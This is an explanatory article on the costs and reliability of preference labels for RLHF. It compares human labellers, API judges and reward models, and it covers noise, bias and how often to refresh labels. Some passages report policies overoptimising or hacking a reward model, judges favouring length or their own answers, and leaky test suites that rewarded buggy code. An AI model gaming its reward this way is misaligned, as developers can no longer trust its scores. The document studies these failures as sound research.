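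This makes claims about saving labels harder to check. Suppose one algorithm reached a certain win rate with 20,000 GPT-4 labels, and a newer algorithm reaches it with 10,000 labels from GPT-6 Luna. The newer algorithm may be more efficient, or Luna may be a better judge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run both algorithms with the same judge, and they can no longer use GPT-4.

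A developer can limit the damage by storing every prompt, response and label. The replacement judge can then relabel the old pairs, though this only measures how often its labels differ from the old judge's. Relabelling 20,000 pairs with Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the successor to GPT-4o, would cost about $4.50 with reasoning turned off.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Labels can also change while a model is still available. Lee and colleagues warn that their PaLM 2 labels may not be exactly reproducible, because Google may change the models it hosts.

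### Running a reward model

A developer who keeps a copy of a reward model doesn't have this problem. The running cost is also easy to estimate. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so for a model with $N$ parameters, a comparison of $T$ tokens costs

$$c = \frac{2NT}{U} \times \frac{g}{3600},$$

where $U$ is the number of operations the GPU completes per second and $g$ is its hourly price. For an eight-billion-parameter model:

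1. Each response, together with its prompt, is 1,000 tokens long, so the two responses make 2,000 tokens.
2. At 16 billion operations per token, the comparison takes 32 trillion operations.
3. A GPU such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak. At a quarter of that speed, the comparison takes 0.13 seconds.
4. At $3 an hour, 0.13 seconds costs about $0.0001.

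The text length, speed and rental price are assumptions. The speed in particular could easily be off by a factor of two, but the cost would still be a small fraction of a cent. On the same assumptions, a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $0.001 per comparison, and one with 0.4 billion would cost about $0.000005.

The estimate assumes that the GPU is always busy, but an online loop may leave it idle some of the time. Online DPO in the AERO experiments used about 64,000 labels in 11 hours. At that pace, a GPU reserved for the oracle would cost $33 a run, or $0.0005 per label, about five times the estimate above. Sharing the oracle between several experiments, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces the idle time.

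A reward model has another advantage when the policy generates many responses per prompt, because it scores each response separately. Scoring 16 responses costs less than a tenth of a cent and is enough to compare all 120 possible pairs. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra about every pair in both orders would take 240 calls and cost at least $2.18.

That advantage comes from scoring each response separately, which some trained judges don't do. The preference model that Dong and colleagues trained takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, so every pair needs its own pass. An API judge can score responses one at a time, so 16 responses take 16 calls. In direct RLAIF, for example, Lee and colleagues prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

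### Paying for the reward model's own labels

The larger expense is usually the labels used to train the reward model. OpenAI's dataset of human preferences between Reddit summaries, which Lee and colleagues used, contains 92,000 comparisons, which would cost about $61,600 at 67 cents each. Training takes about three times as many operations as scoring, so the computation for one pass through the dataset adds only about $30 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

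If the fixed cost is $F$ and the model answers $Q$ queries, the full price of a label is $F/Q + c$. The table gives this price for three ways of getting the 92,000 training labels: buying them from people, buying them from GPT-6.2 Astra at the batch rate with 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, and downloading public ones.

| Queries answered | New human labels ($61,700) | New API labels ($4,500) | Public labels ($30) |
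|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $3.08 | $0.23 | $0.0016 |
| 200,000 | $0.31 | $0.023 | $0.0003 |
| 2,000,000 | $0.031 | $0.0024 | $0.0001 |

At 20,000 queries, a reward model trained on new human labels costs more than four times as much per label as asking people directly. Leaving aside differences in quality, it becomes cheaper than asking people only after it has labeled more queries than it had training labels. It breaks even with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 9.8 cents a label, after about 630,000 queries, and with Luna, using the same amount of reasoning, after about 55 million. Few projects could therefore justify buying human labels for a new reward model just to avoid paying for Luna's.

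Training a reward model on an API judge's labels pays for itself much sooner. The developer can buy the training labels at the half-price batch rate, while queries in an online loop would normally cost the full rate, so training the reward model becomes cheaper than asking GPT-6.2 Astra directly after about 46,000 queries.

These figures assume that the developer pays the fixed cost only once. Lee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes outdated as the policy changes. Training a replacement on new labels adds another fixed cost. Direct RLAIF avoids this by using the general model to score every response.

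Open projects mostly use public labels because other organisations have already paid for them. Even with a public collection ten times as large, one pass of training would cost only about $300, and a developer who downloads a finished reward model avoids that cost too.

Some evidence also suggests that public labels are good enough to use. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier project that used a preference model with just 0.4 billion parameters, trained on varied preference data, to guide repeated rounds of training. The resulting policy won 26.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model and adjusts for length. Dong and colleagues conjecture that such substitutes work because judging generalises better to new cases than generating does. They also released their models, data and code, so other groups can run the same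 judge on new responses, which a closed API doesn't allow once the provider retires the model.

### The three sources side by side

The prices below are for one more label after the developer has paid the fixed costs.

| Source | Price per label | Delay | Fixed cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $0.10 to over $10 | Often a week per delivery from a vendor | Instructions and labeller training; a vendor contract may start at about $500,000 | Stored labels last, but new labellers may disagree with the old ones |
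| API judge | About $0.0002 for GPT-6 Luna without reasoning; about $0.10 for GPT-6.2 Astra with 1,000 reasoning tokens per call | Seconds to minutes, or up to 24 hours at half price | Writing and testing the judge's prompt | Lasts until the provider changes or retires the model |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | About $0.0001 on a busy GPU | A fraction of a second | Nothing for a downloaded model; about $30 with 92,000 public labels; about $62,000 with 92,000 new human labels | The same scores for as long as the developer keeps the model |

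## How labelling errors change the price of useful feedback

Cheap labels are a bad buy if too many of them are wrong, and the cost of useful feedback depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. A tired labeller who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, while a judge that favours long answers is biased and errs in the same direction each time. Developers can buy more labels to average out random errors, but this doesn't remove bias, because the extra labels are skewed in the same way.

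### The price of random error

Suppose a labeller reports the true preference with probability $a$ and the opposite otherwise, whatever the responses contain. If a perfect labeller would choose $y_1$ with probability $p$, this one chooses it with probability

$$q = ap + (1-a)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Labelling errors pull the observed preference towards 50%. If 75% of labels are correct, a true 60–40 preference looks like 55–45, and the smaller gap takes more labels to detect.

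Fisher information, the usual statistical measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, shows how many more. A noisy label carries $(2a-1)^2/[q(1-q)]$ of it about $p$, and a perfect label carries $1/[p(1-p)]$. On a close comparison $p$ and $q$ are both near one half, so the denominators nearly cancel, and the noisy label is worth about

$$(2a-1)^2$$

of a perfect one.

| Accuracy | Share of a perfect label's information | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
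|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 100 |

A labeller who is right 65% of the time must supply about 2.8 times as many labels as one who is right 75% of the time to provide the same information. Random errors remove an even larger share of the information on clear-cut comparisons. If a perfect labeller would choose $y_1$ 90% of the time, a label with 75% accuracy carries about 11% of the information in a perfect label, compared with 25% when the responses are closely matched.

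Dividing the price of a label by $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is its accuracy, gives the price of as much information as one perfect label provides. By this measure, a $1 label with 75% accuracy costs $4 and a 50-cent label with 65% accuracy costs $5.56, so the more expensive label is better value. The price of a label should include the cost of generating the responses, because a noisier judge needs more pairs. For a reward model, whose labels cost almost nothing, generation may be most of the cost.

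There is usually no answer key from which to measure accuracy, but agreement between labellers gives an estimate. Two labellers with the same accuracy and independent errors agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2a-1)^2$. The information in a label is then twice the agreement rate minus one. Lee and colleagues quote agreement of 73–77% for the human labels on Reddit summaries. The midpoint gives 0.5, or an accuracy of about 85%, so at 67 cents a judgement a unit of information costs about $1.34. (This counts differences of taste as errors.)

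The AI judge matched the human label on 78% of the pairs where the labeller was confident. If that is its accuracy, each label provides 0.31 units, which works out to 18 cents a unit at the 2023 GPT-4 price of 5.7 cents per label. The AI judge's price advantage then shrinks from about twelvefold to about sevenfold, and this estimate still assumes that all its errors are random.

If new pairs are cheap, paying several people to judge the same pair is a poor way to deal with random error. When three people are each right 75% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time and is worth 0.47 of a perfect label. If they each label a different pair, the three labels are worth 0.75 of a perfect label in total. Some repeated judgements are still worth buying because they show how noisy the labels are.

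Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a result with the same scaling for a whole policy. With $n$ labels, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them flipped at random, and $d$ adjustable parameters, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Since $1-2\varepsilon$ is the same as $2a-1$, holding this bound fixed takes a number of labels proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and a modified DPO loss,

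$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

whose average over the random flips is the loss on clean labels. The developer has to know or guess $\varepsilon$. The correction also can't restore the lost information, because dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ magnifies whatever noise remains.

### What happens when researchers flip the labels

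In experiments, random errors look much less harmful than this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of up to seven billion parameters on them. By the formula, the flips destroy 84% of the information, but the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

Labelling errors can remove most of the information in a dataset without lowering accuracy nearly as much, because most of the labels weren't adding much. On the dataset that benefited most from size, Shen and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by only 2.4–4.7%. Losing 84% of the information is like halving the dataset about 2.6 times, which at that rate should lower accuracy by 6–12%. The actual loss on that dataset was 6–15%.

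Accuracy also doesn't measure some of the damage from labelling errors. As the share of flipped labels rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. The models still ranked most pairs correctly, but with smaller differences in reward. A policy trained with a fixed KL penalty would then gain less from moving away from its reference policy.

Trained policies show a similar pattern. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), flipping 40% of the labels in an Anthropic dialogue dataset cut DPO's win rate only from 84.5% to 79.6%, and a loss function designed for noisy labels raised it to 82.1%. The damage accelerates as labels approach random, as expected if information falls with $(2a-1)^2$. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that ten more points of noise lowered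 performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

A recent scaling law helps to explain why so much noise does so little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

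$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, in KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. Smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the results closely, even when random labelling changed a third of the labels.

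Flipping 30% of 100,000 labels leaves about as much information as 16,000 clean ones. Because logarithms grow very slowly, the gain in reward under this law (ignoring its constants) shrinks by only about 8%, but recovering that 8% takes 6.25 times as many labels. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore tolerate a good deal of noise, while one who must reach a fixed level of quality needs many more labels.

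Noise also affects how well the results of label-saving experiments carry over to human labellers. Liu and colleagues used a deterministic reward model as an oracle, which makes no random errors. At the human agreement rate above, a developer buying labels from people would need roughly twice as many for close comparisons.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

Take two styles of answer that people like equally, one longer than the other, and a judge that picks the longer one 60% of the time. After 100 labels, the measured preference is 60%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000 it is 60%, give or take half a point. The right answer is 50%, and the extra 9,900 labels have brought the estimate no closer to it. If one label has variance $v$ and the judge's bias is $b$, the expected squared error after $n$ labels is

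$$\frac{v}{n} + b^2,$$

and only the first term shrinks.

A buyer can remove some biases by changing how each pair is presented to the judge. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. The largest mostly favoured the first summary, while the smaller ones favoured the second. Averaging the judgments from both orders cancels a consistent preference for one position. Showing each pair once in a random order halves the number of queries, but turns the bias into random error.

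Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help with length bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found recent models even more vulnerable to wordiness than to position. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by comparing a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter.

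That paper is mainly about a related bias towards answers that contain more information, whether or not they are correct. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. This implies that the judges were usually wrong when the more informative answer was incorrect.

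The result matters for online RLHF because the policy changes the mix of pairs being judged. If the judge rewards detail, the policy learns to write detailed answers, including wrong ones, and the judge has to label more of the kinds of pairs it gets wrong. Its accuracy at the start of training may therefore not hold at the end.

AI judges, including newer models, also tend to favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) had models rank medical answers that included their own, then compared each ranking with the other judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge favoured its own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own about 2.9 ranks higher than the other judges did, and correcting for position made no difference. However, the apparent bias depends on how it is measured. Another GPT judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave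 them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers because it lowered the other models' scores by more.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses adjusting for quality. It also cites work linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If predictability is the cause, the judge can be biased even when the policy wrote both responses. It will favour the one closer to its own style, and training will pull the policy towards that style.

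### Why an average accuracy can mislead

Bias varies by task, so an overall accuracy figure can hide nearly worthless labels on some tasks. For HRLAIF, Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to label pairs and had people check 500 from each main category. They then tried a hybrid procedure for maths and multiple-choice questions. The judge first checks each final answer against a known solution, and any correct response ranks above any incorrect one. It then compares the reasoning only of responses with correct answers.

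| Task | Basic labelling | Information per label | Hybrid labelling | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | About 0 | 82% | 0.41 |
| Maths | 56% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Open questions | 78% | 0.31 | 78% | 0.31 |
| Other | 57% | 0.02 | 57% | 0.02 |
| All | 59% | – | 68% | – |

The information columns use the formula for random errors, so they overstate the information wherever errors are systematic. They still show how much a better procedure can help. Hybrid labelling raised the average price of a prompt with nine responses from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, but it increased the information in a maths label about thirtyfold.

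GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones are far better at maths, so the effect on the policy is more instructive. After the policy was trained on the basic labels, people preferred its responses to the original model's more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 points. The judge had rewarded detail and style over correctness, and the policy had learned to favour them too. With hybrid labels, satisfaction rose by 2.1 points. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall amounts to about eleven responses and the rise to about five.

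Training on labels that are wrong more than half the time pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows this for training with a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. The learning signal is proportional to one minus the sum of two error rates, the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers and the rate at which it rejects right ones. If both rates are $1-a$, this is again $2a-1$, and when it is negative the policy gets worse. Preference datasets may contain groups of pairs that are mostly mislabelled. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference improved the reward model.

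Errors can cluster without showing up in average performance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose automated tests passed some faulty programs. Overall performance stayed within the margin the researchers set in advance, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify without running anything.

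### Human and AI labels in the same experiment

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared human labels with labels from the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models. For each task, they trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model. People judged the policies' outputs. The figures in brackets are corrected for length.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
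|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Human-label policy's win rate over the starting policy | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy's win rate over the starting policy | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| AI-label policy's win rate over the human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Reward models trained on human labels were clearly more accurate, but the final policies were about equally good. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting policy. The reward model trained on AI labels was again less accurate, but only slightly.

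The length correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries, averaging over 160 characters compared with 132 for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating the ratio of the two lengths to the chance of winning, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction removed about half of each policy's lead on summaries, but the two policies stayed close to each other.

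Part of the accuracy gap may come from testing on held-out labels from the same human dataset, since the human-trained reward model had already learned those labellers' habits. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was also a poor guide to usefulness. Lee and colleagues tried a basic and a more detailed prompt for the AI judge on summaries. The basic prompt led to a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

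Combining human and AI labels didn't improve on human labels alone here, although it ought to help if people and AI judges make different mistakes. A policy trained on both sets beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained only on human labels. After correcting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations that might work better, such as training on AI labels first and collecting human labels afterwards.

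### Noisy people and biased models

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. To see how this affects a budget, suppose two styles are equally popular. Human labels cost 67 cents each and are right on average, while AI labels cost 5.7 cents each and favour the longer style by ten points.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
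|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.70 | 10 | 16 points | 118 | 11 points |
| $67 | 100 | 5 points | 1,175 | 10 points |
| $670 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 11,750 | 10 points |

The AI judge is the better buy for budgets up to about $15, and people are above that. If the bias is two points instead of ten, the crossover moves to about $380. This fits Lambert's advice that newcomers should try AI feedback first. He expects that larger operations will probably add human feedback later, perhaps by sending only the hard cases to people. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic comparisons tend to find AI data about as good.

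The rule is a generalisation from experience, and both halves have exceptions. People have biases too. The evaluators in the PaLM 2 experiment evidently preferred longer summaries, since correcting for length cut the win rates so much. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models human mistakes as depending on the content of the responses, and if they do, buying more labels won't average them out. Lambert acknowledges that AI judges can be inconsistent. Human labels are also less biased only to the extent that the labellers resemble the people who will use the model.

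### Optimising against a fixed judge

A reward-model label costs about a hundredth of a cent, so a developer can query the model millions of times, which makes its biases more dangerous. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and the longer it runs, the more of the improvement in score comes from errors in the reward model. Beyond some point, true quality falls as the score rises, which researchers call overoptimisation.

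In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured at OpenAI how optimising against an imperfect reward model affects true quality. Tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. When they optimised against the smaller models, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

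They describe the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the developer samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and with reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the first formula. Choosing the best of about 150 responses gives the maximum true reward, 1.0. Choosing the best of 60,000, 400 times as many, gives only 0.66.

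Random error alone can't produce this fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the expected true reward rises by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

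Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Penalising length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before the policy has finished one pass through its training data.

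A developer can stop early, and a KL penalty had much the same effect in the OpenAI experiments, but knowing when to stop is harder. The law that Aouad and colleagues propose suggests letting the KL divergence grow in line with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels that trained the reward model. Later queries to the reward model don't add to $M$, so making ten times as many would not change the achievable gain. Increasing the number of original labels from 20,000 to 200,000, for example, would raise it by about 11%.

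The theorem assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover online RLHF, in which earlier labels influence which responses the oracle labels next. The difference could matter, because *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may not find the best policy, even with unlimited labels, if all the labels are for the starting policy's responses.

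## How often to collect new feedback from the current model

A developer can keep a reward model accurate by collecting labels on some of the policy's latest responses and adding them to its training data. How often to do this depends largely on who or what provides the labels. People may take a week to deliver labels that an API judge returns in seconds, and each refresh adds overhead.

### Why labels go stale

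A label compares two particular responses. It says little about pairs that differ in some other way. Xiong and colleagues make this precise for a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of a response. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of two responses. After the oracle has compared pairs with differences $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

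$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Suppose responses vary only in politeness and accuracy, and $\lambda = 1$. If 10,000 old pairs differ by one unit of politeness and four differ by one unit of accuracy, the uncertainty is 0.01 for a new pair that differs in politeness and 0.45 for one that differs in accuracy. Another 10,000 politeness comparisons wouldn't change the second figure. The dataset is large but its coverage is poor.

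RLHF causes this problem by moving the policy towards responses that the starting policy rarely wrote. Xiong and colleagues note that the KL divergence from the starting policy passed 25 in Anthropic's early experiments. At that divergence, a typical response from the trained policy is about $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, times more probable than under the starting policy, so a developer could sample the starting policy for years without seeing one like it.

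Responses in public datasets often differ from the policy's own even before training starts, because a different model wrote them. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap and a second one that opens as the policy changes. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that a starting policy's responses tend to be mediocre, so a reward model trained on them is least reliable on the very good responses that training should produce.

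In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured when this starts to matter by training a separate reward model on each half of their human labels. They optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave the policy higher scores.

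### How the oracle's delay sets the schedule

If a developer splits $N$ labels over $F$ rounds, each round has $N/F$ labels. When the oracle takes time $D$ to label a batch and the developer needs time $R$ to retrain and generate new responses, the whole run takes

$$F\,(D + R).$$

With an AI judge, $F$ can be in the thousands. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), 5,000 updates of online DPO with AI feedback took about 12 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips, or less than nine seconds per update. If each update had to wait a week for human labels, the same run would take 96 years.

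Developers who use human feedback therefore make many updates for each batch of labels. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected labels from crowdworkers in three stages. The first used responses from their initial models, and the second used responses that early reward models had rated highly. In the third, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and had crowdworkers label the new policy's responses. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier data. The weekly retraining also added more high-quality responses to the dataset, which had previously contained few of them. An experiment that held the size of the dataset fixed also showed an improvement, so the gain did not come only from having more labels.

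Meta also used a roughly weekly schedule for Llama 2, according to Xiong and colleagues. It started with 1.5 million public comparisons, kept them in the training mix throughout, and added 1.4 million new ones. At $0.50 to $10 each, the new labels would have cost between $700,000 and $14 million.

Lambert cautions that the need for fresh data is not well documented, although the reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several stages of training. He also notes that people use "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to mean responses from the current family of models, so labels on responses from last month's version may count.

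### Three schedules in practice

Iterative DPO, as Xiong and colleagues implement it, is close to the weekly schedule but with a reward model in place of the people:

1. Train the starting policy with DPO on an initial set of labelled pairs.
2. For each new prompt, sample one response from the newly trained policy and one from the starting policy.
3. Ask the oracle which is better and add the pair to the dataset.
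4. Go back to the starting policy and train it with DPO on all the pairs collected so far.

Dong and colleagues changed two of these steps in *RLHF Workflow*. They continued training from the latest policy instead of starting over, and they sampled 16 responses to each prompt, half at a lower temperature, which makes the sampling less random. A reward model trained on public labels scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a preference pair for DPO. They used this reward model instead of their pairwise preference model partly because it made length easier to penalise.

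Guo and colleagues collected new labels for every DPO update. Each time, the policy generated two responses to each of 128 prompts, and the largest PaLM 2 model judged every pair in both orders.

| Source | Oracle | Rounds | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Reward model, 13 billion parameters | 3 | 25,000 initial and 52,000 new | Oracle preferred it to offline DPO on 67% of prompts |
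| Dong and colleagues | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 60,000 prompts, one best–worst pair each | 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 22.5% for offline DPO |
| Guo and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | Every update | About 256,000 in the first 2,000 updates | People preferred its summaries to offline DPO's in 64% of cases and the reverse in 8% |

Only Xiong and colleagues matched the number of labels exactly, giving offline DPO 77,000 pairs from the starting policy. They also used their oracle to score the final policies, which favours a method that queried it during training. However, a GPT-4 evaluation on 100 prompts gave similar results, with 42 wins for iterative DPO, 13 losses and 45 ties. Iterative DPO's responses were longer, averaging 263 tokens against 241, which may explain part of its lead.

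*RLHF Workflow* would need many more labels if people judged the responses. Finding the best and worst of 16 responses takes at least 22 pairwise comparisons, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. For 60,000 prompts, that comes to 1.32 million comparisons, or $660,000 at 50 cents each. A reward model needs 960,000 scores, which cost very little.

Guo and colleagues changed the source of the labels as well as the schedule, training offline DPO on human labels and online DPO on AI labels. The source mattered, because labelling every batch didn't make up for a weak judge. According to Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO on 82% of prompts with the largest PaLM 2 model as judge, 47% with a smaller one and 36% with the smallest. Human raters scored the version with the smallest judge more favourably than Gemini Pro did, about level with offline DPO.

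Guo and colleagues needed 256,000 labels before the policy's behaviour visibly changed. At 67 cents each, human labels would have cost about $172,000, and a team as fast as Skywork's would have taken at least 85 weeks to produce them. Labels from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off would cost about $58.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Online training gives the policy both new responses and new labels, and either could produce the benefit. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues separated the two in a controlled comparison at Google DeepMind.

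A model with 11 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled every pair in four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new pairs from the policy at every update. Both methods used the same loss, a relative of DPO, and neither got any more labels from the large model. (The DeepMind classification described earlier would call both of them offline RLHF.)

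The online policies were generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. So fresh responses helped, although all the preference information came from the same existing labels.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

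- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. In the original order, these pairs reproduce the online run exactly. Shuffled, they were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations.
- **Better responses.** They built an offline dataset from the finished online policy's responses, which were very good. A policy trained on it improved only slightly on its starting point.
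- **Better judgement of pairs.** Offline policies were more accurate than online ones at picking the preferred response in the original dataset, but wrote worse responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to quality.
- **The loss or the size of the model.** The gap remained with a different type of loss and with larger policies.

None of these explains the gap by itself. The offline method did improve when its data came from a model close to the starting policy, much like the data in the first stage of an online run. A pair of responses seems to improve the policy most when the policy might currently generate both, so a pair that is useful early in training can be nearly useless later.

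The results of Xiong and colleagues support the same conclusion. They also tested a method that trains a reward model on the 77,000 offline labels, then generates new responses in stages and uses the reward model to label them. It reached an average oracle score of 2.59, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. The methods differ in other ways too, but this one achieved most of iterative DPO's improvement over offline DPO without any new oracle labels.

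Labelling new responses with a reward model only works while the reward model can still judge them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a frozen reward model in place of the PaLM 2 judge. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained directly on the judge's feedback. Some of that loss may have occurred because the reward model was an imperfect copy of the judge, even on familiar responses.

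A developer can refresh responses and labels at different rates. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the policy and a cheap judge. The more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 reviews a limited number of responses, and the judge receives its written comments during training.

### How few rounds are enough

Even a single extra round can bring a large part of the benefit. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) split about 10,000 labels across different numbers of rounds. Its method changes DPO's penalty to keep the policy close to the model that wrote the latest batch of responses, rather than to the starting model. With only one round, those are the same model, so the method is identical to offline DPO.

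| Method | Rounds of labelling | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Moving from one round of labelling to labelling every update raised BPO's win rate against reference texts. Two rounds gave about half of that gain on summaries and about three-fifths on dialogue. BPO with two rounds also did roughly as well as ordinary online DPO with hundreds. That is encouraging for anyone buying human labels, because two rounds are much easier to arrange than hundreds.

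This result has limitations. The policy had only two billion parameters, and the same reward model supplied both the labels and the final grades, so the experiment couldn't detect overoptimisation. Each new round also resets the penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further. Xiong and colleagues object to this kind of reset because many small permitted moves can add up to a large one, leaving little restraint on the final policy. Training also became less stable, and Xu and colleagues had to train five sets of add-on weights and merge them because training with one set broke down early.

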